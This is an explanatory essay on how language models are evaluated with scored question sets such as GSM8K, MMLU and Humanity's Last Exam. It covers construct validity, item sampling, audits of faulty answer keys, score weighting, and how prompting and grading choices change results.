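# Language models as research subjects: what scored question sets can and cannot show

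## What a study of a language model with scored questions consists of

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it is given. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude answer exam questions, write software and give advice. Most of these abilities emerged from training on very large amounts of text, without anyone deliberately building them in. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues point out in *Machine Psychology* (2024) that even a model's developers do not know directly what it can do, so researchers have to test it.

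In the usual test, a researcher gives the model a fixed collection of questions, scores the answers according to a rule, and infers something about the model from the score. The questions and scoring rule together are called a question set, or benchmark. Most question sets have right answers. Others borrow items from personality or moral-judgement questionnaires, and their scoring rule assigns each response to a trait instead of marking it right or wrong.

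### One question, from prompt to score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a paper from OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems. About 7,500 are for training models and 1,000 for testing them. Contractors wrote the problems and other contractors solved them. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a problem entered the set only if the writer's and solver's answers agreed. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors that spoil them.

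In one of the items, taken from the copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins for her friends and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she earns a day. In the reference solution, she sells 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and earns 9 × 2 = 18 dollars, so the answer key lists 18.

The prompt is the text the model receives, and it usually contains more than the question. EvalScope, a software package for running such tests, can place solved problems before the question, including one about Natalia, who sold clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May. That problem comes from the training part of GSM8K, so it doesn't reveal any test answers. An instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box follows the question about the ducks.

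The model then builds its reply out of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the model computes again with the new token added. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that after "16 − 3 − 4 =" the model gives the token "9" a probability of 0.90 and "8" a probability of 0.10. At temperature 1 these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the software draws the 9 almost 99 times in 100, and at 2 only 75 times. Drawing the 8 would probably change the final answer to 16. At temperature 0 the software always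 takes the most likely token, though answers can still differ between runs. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, attributes this to rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes in the provider's equipment and unannounced updates to the model.

The probabilities come from training. A large model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them little by little so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on chosen material. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned models of OpenAI's GPT-3 family on the training problems before testing the models. A model with 6 billion parameters reached an accuracy of 20.6% when fine-tuned to write out the intermediate steps, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give just the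 final number.

Once the reply is complete, a program extracts the number in the box and compares it with the key. An answer of 18 earns one point and any other number earns none. The working does not count, and Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning. This could easily happen with the ducks question, because adding the number of eggs, 16, to the price of an egg, 2, also gives 18.

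Researchers repeat this for every test item and report the share of correct answers. In 2021 scores were so low that Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by an extrapolation they call naive, that a fine-tuned model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they tested. But CodeSOTA, a website that tracks scores, lists Claude 3 Haiku, a small model released in March 2024, at 88.9%, and leading models now score close to 100%. Evaluators call a question set saturated when it no longer separates the best models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises testers of the most capable models to check for saturation before they choose a set.

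### From the score to a conclusion

A score of 95% on GSM8K measures a model's accuracy on about a thousand particular questions. People almost always want to learn more than that, which takes a chain of inferences. They first use the score to estimate the model's accuracy on similar questions outside the set. They then treat that estimate as evidence of an abstract property, such as mathematical reasoning. Finally, they use the property to predict behaviour elsewhere, for instance that the model will keep a shop's accounts correctly.

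A researcher has to estimate even a model's accuracy on the items themselves, because its answers vary by chance. Each item i has a probability pᵢ that the model solves it. If the model solves the duck problem in nine runs out of ten, pᵢ for that problem is about 0.9. The average of pᵢ over all items in the set is the model's benchmark accuracy. The average over the wider population of questions that the items represent is its generalized accuracy. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, treat these as separate quantities that need different calculations. Generalized accuracy is less certain, because other writers would have come up with other problems. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized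 accuracy.

More questions of the same kind narrow that uncertainty, but they may not strengthen the inference to an abstract property. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined after it. The evidence fits both words equally well, yet they lead to different expectations about emeralds first examined after that date. Likewise, a thousand correct GSM8K answers fit "reasons mathematically" and "solves short word problems of two to eight steps" equally well. Only questions outside GSM8K can distinguish the two descriptions.

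Even when every earlier step of a study is sound, its prediction of how the model will behave elsewhere can be wrong, because the system people use often differs from the one tested. For example, a company may connect the model to a database and have staff check its output. Reynolds recalls that sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them, but that a later evaluation found invented content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

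Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), describes validation as laying out the whole argument from responses to conclusion and judging each inference and assumption. Reynolds accepts this but warns that two well-supported findings do not automatically form a single argument. The warning seems right for AI, where different organisations produce different pieces of the evidence. A high GSM8K score and a successful trial in an accounts department may both be sound, but the score may add nothing to the case for using the model there.

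### Constructs, reliability and validity

Psychologists worked out the vocabulary for these steps long before language models existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association considered what research a test needs before publication. The main novelty in its report was the term "construct validity". Cronbach and Meehl, both members of the committee, explained the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), where they defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is an example, and so is mathematical reasoning if one allows that models as well as people can have the attribute.

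Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle may care only whether the scores predict good work later, and a correlation between the two is enough to show that (predictive validity). A tester may instead care about a specific range of tasks, in which case the items have to be a fair sample of that range (content validity). Construct validity is necessary when neither an outcome nor a range of tasks fully defines what the tester wants to measure.

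Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference with an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating can use this figure without saying what the test measures. But if the tester claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, for example, and ambitious students might sweat at the thought of failing. So the tester collects more evidence from fellow students' ratings of tenseness, responses to electric shock, and differences between groups of patients. If the scores have almost no relation to social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. No single correlation is enough to support the anxiety interpretation, which has to explain the whole pattern of results better than the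 alternatives do.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) later combined the separate kinds of validity into one concept and insisted that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. GSM8K can therefore be good evidence for one claim about a model and poor evidence for another. Messick names two problems that affect all assessments to some degree. A test can leave out important parts of the construct, as GSM8K leaves out geometry and proof if the construct is mathematics as a whole. Its scores can also reflect something besides the construct. A model that works out the correct answer, 18, but doesn't put it in the required box loses a point for a reason unrelated to arithmetic, and a model that has seen the problem before may gain one.

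Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) compares an unreliable test to a thermometer that reads 98.6, 103.2 and 95.1 °F for the same healthy person. Poor reliability limits the evidence for validity, because the correlation between a test and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the highest possible correlation is √0.40, or about 0.63. A highly reliable test may still not be valid, just as a fever thermometer in boiling water gives the same wrong maximum reading every time.

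AI researchers took up these ideas late and unevenly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes the documentation of question sets for often leaving the construct implicit. Reynolds cites a review of 445 question sets that found weaknesses in construct validity.

### Four roles for a model

How much evidence a study needs depends on the model's role in it. Lin distinguishes four roles, which the problem about Janet's ducks can illustrate. The model is a research tool if a teacher uses it to mark pupils' solutions, and an evaluation target if a researcher tests how well it solves such problems itself. It is a simulator of humans if someone uses it to predict the answers a class of ten-year-olds would give, and a cognitive model if a psychologist proposes that it works through the problem much as a child does.

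| Role | What the researcher claims | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | The model does a particular task accurately | Agreement with human judges or another trusted standard |
| Evaluation target | The model shows a stable pattern that fits a construct | Items that cover the construct; consistent results across runs and wordings; relations to other measures that theory predicts; evidence about how the answers arise |
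| Human simulator | The model's answers match those of a defined human population | Most of the same evidence, and a match with data from that population in averages, spread and correlations |
| Cognitive model | The model's internal processes resemble human ones | All of this, and experiments that alter or disable parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts |

Lin calls it a category error to claim that a model understands other people's beliefs on evidence that would only show it works as a tool. The subject here is the model as a target of evaluation. Its role as a cognitive model is discussed only where a claim about how it reasons requires the evidence that role would need.

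Using a model to simulate people is different from testing whether it can solve problems, although the prompts can look identical. A ten-year-old who forgets the eggs that Janet eats and bakes will answer 32. If most of the class makes this mistake, a model that answers 18 has solved the problem but has not simulated the class. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of models in place of participants and describes one comparison with 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, the simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Hullman and colleagues conclude that simulated answers can help researchers explore ideas, but that confirming a hypothesis about people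 requires human data and a statistical correction for the model's errors.

### How a model differs from a human participant

A researcher can copy a model and reset it, so each question can go to a fresh session that keeps nothing from earlier ones. This prevents fatigue and practice effects, and the researcher can test one problem in twenty wordings without earlier versions affecting later answers. Few experiments on people allow such control. However, copies of one model do not count as separate participants. Lin gives the example of a study that analyses 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 participants. This mistake, called pseudoreplication, makes the results look far more precise than they are.

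A model may also have seen the test questions during training. The GSM8K problems and their solutions, for example, have been on public websites for years, and models train on text from the internet. This exposure, called contamination, can raise a score without any gain in ability. One remedy is to keep the questions private, and NIST (2026) has begun a programme that tests volunteered models on hidden data in a closed environment.

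Researchers can question a model as many times as their budget allows. This lets them estimate pᵢ closely for every item, whereas a human participant would answer each item only once. It also makes it easy to try dozens of prompts and temperatures and publish only the combination that gave a striking result. Lin recommends fixing a stopping rule in advance, such as sampling until the 95% confidence interval for the average is within 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale.

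Finally, the company that provides a model can change it, sometimes without notice. If an update falls between the two halves of a before-and-after experiment, researchers can mistake its effect for that of the treatment. A later team that repeats the study may also be testing a different system under the same name. In one study that Lin cites, the personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed stable over about four months and two versions. Researchers can't count on such stability, so Lin advises them to use a programming interface that lets them select an exact version, and to record the version and date of every query. If a developer has published a model's parameters, researchers can keep their own copy and run the same model years later.

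## How large question sets are built across subjects

GSM8K covers one school subject. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 much harder questions in dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected them from academic experts (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

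People who build large question sets follow roughly the same steps. They define what they want to measure, decide which subjects and tasks belong in the set, and collect or write items with answers. Reviewers check the items, the makers discard some, and a formula combines the subject scores into one.

### Defining the construct and its domain

In the draft guide that NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a tester's first task is to define the evaluation's objectives and select question sets to match. A definition helps if people can use it to decide which questions belong. "Mathematical reasoning" leaves open whether to include a proof about prime numbers or a question about reading a graph, but "solving word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic" excludes both. With a definition that precise, the makers can plan how many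 items to include for each combination of topic and kind of task.

For MMLU, by contrast, students gathered questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for graduate and medical exams, so the number of questions on each subject probably depended partly on what they could find. MMLU's makers said they aimed to measure knowledge that models acquire in training. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) shows how later researchers broadened this claim. In 2024 the makers of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, listed MMLU among the benchmarks that measure "general intelligence", which MMLU's makers had never claimed. The questions had not changed, so the broader claim needed its own evidence.

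### Where the items come from

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 question sets, including their sources. Only a third relied on a single source, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Source of items | Share of the 445 sets | Advantage | Limit on what a score can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items that the makers write | 43.3% | They can fit the definition closely, and models have not seen them | They reflect the writers' interests and mistakes |
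| Older question sets | 42.6% | They cost little and allow comparison with earlier results | They bring along old errors and gaps, and models may know them |
| Human exams and other existing material | 38.2% | Professionals have often checked them, and human scores may exist | Their authors chose them to separate human candidates |
| Text that language models generate | 31.2% | Makers can produce thousands of items quickly | Someone has to check that the items are correct and relevant |
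| Templates with changeable names and numbers | No figure | A program can supply fresh items with computed answers | They cover only the patterns the template's author thought of |

A less obvious problem is that exams for people leave out skills a model may lack. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on these problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers, which language models have found difficult. Exams also leave out whatever every candidate can do, because such questions would not distinguish one candidate from another.

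Models can fail at tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts for such tasks, including counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. A set made up of professional exams would not have revealed this weakness.

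### How makers choose among possible items

Any question set is a sample from a much larger number of possible questions. Suppose a team wants to know how well a model answers the questions small businesses ask accountants.

A team that uses some old accountancy exams because they are easy to download has a convenience sample. The score supports a claim about those exams, and any wider claim depends on an argument that real questions resemble them. In criterion sampling, the team includes every question that meets a rule, such as being posted on a certain forum in 2026 and answered by a qualified accountant. It can then make claims about questions that meet the rule, but the rule may favour easy questions, since accountants may skip harder ones. In targeted sampling, the team divides the field into topics such as tax, payroll and loans, and picks questions for each. This shows where the model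 is weak, but the overall average depends on how many questions the team chose from each topic.

Random sampling requires a full list of questions to draw from. If an accountancy firm has kept every question it received in a year, a team can draw 500 at random and estimate a model's accuracy on the whole list, with a calculable margin of error. The team can also draw at random within each topic, which guarantees that rare topics appear.

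A large convenience sample can give a less accurate estimate than a small random one. Suppose 30% of the firm's questions involve large numbers, and a model gets 60% of these right and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 84.5%. Testing it on 10,000 exam questions that involve only small numbers would give an estimate of 95%, with a margin of error of less than half a point, but that estimate would be more than ten points too high. A random sample of 200 of the firm's questions would usually give an estimate within five points of the correct figure.

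In Bean and colleagues' review, 12.3% of the question sets used convenience sampling alone and another 27.0% used it in part. Counting sets that combined methods, 55.2% used targeted sampling, 46.2% used criterion sampling and only 17.1% used random sampling. When items are not drawn from a defined population, it is hard to say what accuracy on a set estimates beyond those items.

### A review of 445 question sets

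Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The papers dated from 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and from 2020 to 2024 for the others. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" in titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these and kept 522. In a check on 50 papers, it kept eight of the nine that a human reader would have kept, plus two that the reader would have excluded. Twenty-nine experts then read the 522 papers, accepted 445 and answered a long questionnaire about each.

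According to the experts, 78.2% of the papers defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were of concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the sets used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones. Exact matching against a key was by far the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of sets. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. About a third compared models with people, and 53.4% offered evidence that their set measured what was claimed. Bean and colleagues conclude that almost every paper had at least one weakness.

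The percentages for definitions and sampling methods are rough, because the experts who assessed the papers often disagreed about them. Two experts independently assessed each of 46 papers, and their answers matched 68.1% of the time on average. Bean and colleagues correct for chance with the formula (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where P is the observed agreement and k is the number of possible answers, so 0 means agreement no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The average corrected value was 0.52. The experts agreed on whether a paper defined its construct in 53.7% of cases, which gives only 0.07 for a yes-or-no question. Their choices of sampling methods overlapped by 37.8%, which gives a corrected value of 0.12. They agreed on more than 90% of papers about simpler matters, such as whether the question set is publicly available.

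The review ends in eight recommendations for anyone who builds a question set:

1. Define the construct, state what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only the construct. If answers need a strict format, for instance, test separately whether models can produce it.
3. Choose items that represent the whole domain, check their quality, and include variations to which models are known to be sensitive.
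4. When reusing older data, document its strengths and weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Test for contamination and keep some items private.
6. Report the number of items and the uncertainty of the scores, and use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Study the wrong answers to find out whether they come from a lack of the ability in question or from something else.
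8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring are good evidence for the construct.

Bean and colleagues apply these to GSM8K. They approve of its clear scope and newly written problems but note that it lacks a private set of items and an analysis of errors. They conclude that it is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that its creators should have explained how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly.

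The review also lists its limits. It leaves out question sets that companies published without peer review and those in specialist journals, its automatic screening may have dropped relevant papers, and most papers had only one main reviewer. HLE came out in 2025, too late to be included.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

When Phan and colleagues were collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam, the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU. To get a harder set, they tested each submitted question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rejected it if the models could answer it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these passed the test and went to human reviewers. Contributors of the best questions received prizes from a $500,000 fund. Phan and colleagues later removed questions that models could answer with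 a web search but not without one and, according to Scale AI's research arm, Scale Labs, replaced some of them from a backup pool.

The procedure worked, in that o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored only about 8% in the paper. But it also made the set unfair to the models used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the makers keep only the 400 that A failed. If B solves 120 of those, it scores 30% and A scores zero, although they did equally well on the original thousand. A would score slightly above zero on a second run because its answers vary by chance. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes close to zero are weak evidence of progress. Comparisons are fairer between models that weren't used for filtering, though a model that makes similar mistakes to a filtering model is still at a disadvantage.

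Filtering also concentrates errors in the answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer attached, and a model can solve 90% of the 950 sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and leaves 95. It removes hardly any of the faulty ones, because a correct answer will not match the wrong key. The faulty share rises from 5% to about a third (50 of 145). If a better model solves 98% of the sound questions, only 19 of them remain and almost three quarters of the set is faulty. The makers of a difficult set therefore depend heavily on human reviewers to remove faulty questions, and HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

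*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item about a technique in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. A model taking the test had to state how often tokens are accepted if the same model plays both roles. The answer key had "less than 1", on the grounds that computers round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. In theory the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the correct answer is exactly 1. A model that gave this answer would have been marked wrong, and that failure would have counted in favour of including the item in the set.

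### Audits of the answer keys

In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the best-known audit of MMLU, Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer marked as correct, an unclear question or more than one correct option. Error rates vary widely by subject, and 57% of the virology questions they checked had problems. The virology errors barely affect a model's overall score, but they make its virology score almost useless.

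The dispute over HLE began in July 2025, when FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of its tools and independent experts to check the set's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

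Phan and colleagues responded with two 200-item audits of HLE and added the results to their paper. Experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of items in the general audit and on 18% in the one that concentrated on biology, chemistry and health. With only 200 items, the second figure could be off by about five points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between it and FutureHouse's figure. Most of the gap seems to come from the rule for counting an item as disputed. The 18% rises to 25% if a single expert's dissent is enough. Phan and colleagues have also started HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to keep updating.

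Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 items. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Almost three quarters of the items were therefore not accepted at first, but about half of these still had a valid answer. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which is not scored, and the uncertain items include questions that nobody on the team was qualified to settle.

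The corrections raised models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average. Gains were far larger on the items whose question or answer key had changed, where GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8 points over the full set, less than most of its rivals, so the company does not seem to have favoured its model. The faulty items had mainly made all the models look worse than they were. Correcting them narrowed some gaps between the seven models with published results but did not change their order.

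These results also fit the idea that filtering had let in easy questions with wrong answer keys. All seven models did better on the corrected items than on the revised set as a whole. Grok 4.1, the weakest, scored 43% on the corrected items and 29% overall. Another possible explanation is that the new keys were biased towards answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used models to check answers and suggest repairs, although experts made the final decisions.

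The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, adopted it in October and measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the original HLE using tools. If every disagreement in the makers' general audit were due to a wrong answer key, a perfect model would score only about 85% on the original set, not far above the best current scores. Artificial Analysis now lists HLE under legacy evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods.

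### Combining subjects into one score

Sühr and colleagues count 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions in MMLU. If an evaluator pools all the questions and reports the share of correct answers, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry. Take two invented models:

| | Law | Chemistry | All questions pooled | Both subjects equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 84.1% | 70% |
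| Model B | 80% | 90% | 81.5% | 85% |

Model A scores higher if the evaluator pools the law and chemistry questions, but model B scores 15 points higher if the two subjects count equally. The models tie when law carries 80% of the weight. In the pool, law carries 85% because MMLU happens to have more questions on law than on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues see no reason why law should indicate general intelligence better than chemistry does.

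Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the result depends on how the makers divide up the subjects. MMLU splits law into three subjects (professional law, international law and jurisprudence) and chemistry into two (high school and college). If these five count equally, law gets 60% of the weight, and B leads by 84 to 74. A law firm and a chemical laboratory would have good reasons to choose different weights, and for either one the separate subject scores are more useful than any average. About four in five of the sets in Bean and colleagues' review come with scores for parts of the set.

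The same problem arises when evaluators combine whole question sets. In the latest version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, and another 10% to a set of 40 difficult physics questions. So one physics question counts as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond and moves the index by a quarter of a point. Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57, a gap that GPT-6 Astra could close by answering four more physics questions correctly.

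With the new version of the index, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters) grew from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis had changed the index's weights, replaced several tests, and moved most of the index to private data. The gap may have widened because open-weight models had benefited more from public test questions or because they are weaker at the newly added tasks, but the index alone cannot show which.

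### Broad sets and small samples

A broad set can reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to look for. It also makes models easy to compare, because everyone can use the same questions. Sühr and colleagues mention one public leaderboard with more than 4,500 models, too many for any team of experts to examine individually. Once the set exists and a program can mark the answers, each further test takes little work. NIST notes that automated tests are particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

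Bean and colleagues argue that a smaller, well-designed set can have higher construct validity than a large one and cost less to run. One reason is that experts can review each item more carefully. Spending five minutes on each of 2,500 items takes about 208 hours. In that time, the same experts could spend an hour on each of 200 items, which is often enough to solve a problem independently or look up the research behind an answer. A small team can also replace 200 items more easily once they have leaked or become too easy.

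A set of 200 questions spread over 57 subjects has only three or four per subject, far too few to show that a model is weak in virology, for example. A small set can also be a poor sample. Kelly and colleagues selected their prompts partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising, so their results reveal weaknesses but do not show how often a model fails at everyday tasks. A broad set is better for locating a model's strengths and weaknesses. For estimating its accuracy in a particular kind of work, a few hundred carefully checked questions drawn at random from that work are better evidence than thousands that happened to be available.

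## How eliciting and grading answers changes the score

A researcher with sound questions and a correct answer key still has to decide how to prompt the model and how to grade its replies. These decisions can change a score by more than the gap between successive versions of a model, so a score describes a model and a procedure together. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) tests 14 models with three prompt set-ups each and counts each combination as a separate system, for a total of 42.

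| Part of the procedure | What it can change | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and layout | Whether the model understands the task and whether the marking program can read the answer | Try several equivalent versions and report the average and the range |
| Worked examples | The method and answer format that the model copies | Take them from outside the test items, keep their number and order fixed, and publish them |
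| Order of options | Which option the model picks when it is unsure | Move the correct answer through every position |
| System prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) | The length, caution and format of replies | Use the product's own prompt to study a product, and otherwise one short published prompt for all models |
| Temperature | How much the answers vary between runs | Record the setting and run the test several times |
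| Reasoning allowance | How much working the model does before it answers | Test several levels and report the cost of each |
| Output limit | Whether a long reply reaches its answer | Set the limit well above the usual length and count unfinished replies separately |
| Tools | Whether the model has to calculate or remember unaided | List every tool and block searches that could find the answer key |
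| Repeated attempts | Whether the score describes a typical try or the best one | Fix the number of attempts and the selection rule in advance |
| Changes by the provider | Which system answers under a given name | Record versions and dates, and include a model with published parameters for comparison |

The reasoning allowance and the output limit can together make a model look far weaker than it is. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model from Alibaba, scored 7.9% on 500 competition mathematics problems with its long "thinking" mode on. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the model repeated itself until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems. After OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra altered 0.016% of the model's parameters, the score rose to 48.1%. This sixfold gain came mainly from stopping the loops, since the unaltered model scores 44% to 52% at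 the same limit with thinking off, which is its default setting. A separate count of unfinished replies would have revealed the problem.

When a model gets several attempts at a problem, its score depends on how they are combined. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its tries, at least one of three tries succeeds 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³), but all three succeed only 21.6% of the time (0.6³). If a paper mentions "three attempts" without giving the rule for combining them, the score could be either figure.

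### Wording, layout and the marking rule

The best-known early experiment on layout is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Sclar, Choi and colleagues. They kept the content of each prompt the same and varied only details such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label like "Answer". On one task, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B scored 76 percentage points higher with one layout than with another. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), by Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, cites the 76-point gap as a reason to publish prompts. That gap is an extreme case, since the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points over 53 tasks. Larger models and additional worked examples did not remove the effect.

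Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions in *State of What Art?* (2024), which covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million test instances. Changing the wording could alter the models' ranking as well as their scores. The paper recommends the score with the best prompt for a developer who will pick one prompt for one application, and the average across prompts for someone who wants to know how a model performs across many users' phrasings.

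Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how sensitive they are to a prompt's wording. *POSIX* (2024) proposes an index of this sensitivity and notes that announcements of widely used models often omit this sensitivity. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but cannot tell which will work best, so a researcher cannot simply ask a model for the best wording.

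In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the marking. A program that marks by exact match can miss correct answers, and it may miss more of them with one wording than with another. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of arithmetic problems with either of two wordings. With the first wording, the program misses 2% of the correct answers, perhaps because the model wrote "eighteen dollars" where the key has 18. With the second, it misses 20%. The model therefore scores 88% with the first wording and 72% with the second, although it solved 90% of the problems both times.

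Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six question sets with 12 prompt templates. When they replaced rigid marking with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models became more stable. This is good evidence that earlier studies had counted some marking errors as instability in the models. Strict marking is still useful when the format of an answer matters, since a bookkeeping program that needs a number cannot use "eighteen dollars". A more tolerant marker would not have improved Qwen's score, because its replies looped and never reached an answer.

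### Guessing and other shortcuts in multiple choice

Multiple choice avoids most problems of phrasing. The marking program either looks for a letter in the model's reply or compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The two methods can disagree because the most probable letter is not always the answer the model would give after writing out its reasoning. Hua and colleagues found that marking by probabilities was another source of apparent prompt sensitivity.

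The main drawback of multiple-choice questions is that a model can guess. If it knows a share K of the answers and picks at random among m options on the rest, its expected score is K + (1 − K)/m. A model that knows 60% of a set of four-option questions will score 0.60 + 0.40/4, or 70%. One that knows only 20% will score 40%, so the first model knows three times as much but scores less than twice as high. A researcher can estimate K from the score S with (S − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m), which turns 70% back into 60%. This works only if the model guesses blindly. If the first model can rule out two wrong options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it scores 80%, and the formula gives 73% instead of 60%.

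A model may also favour one answer position. If the model that knows 60% of the answers always picks option A on the other questions, its score could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on how many of those questions have A as the correct answer. If the tester presents every question four times, with the correct answer in each position once, the average returns to 70%.

The answer options can reveal which one is correct, for instance when the correct one is longer and more carefully qualified. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested this in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) by hiding the questions and showing four models only the options from three question sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 points. This shows that the options contain usable clues, but it doesn't show whether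 models rely on them when they can see the question. They also found signs that models can partly work out the missing question, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

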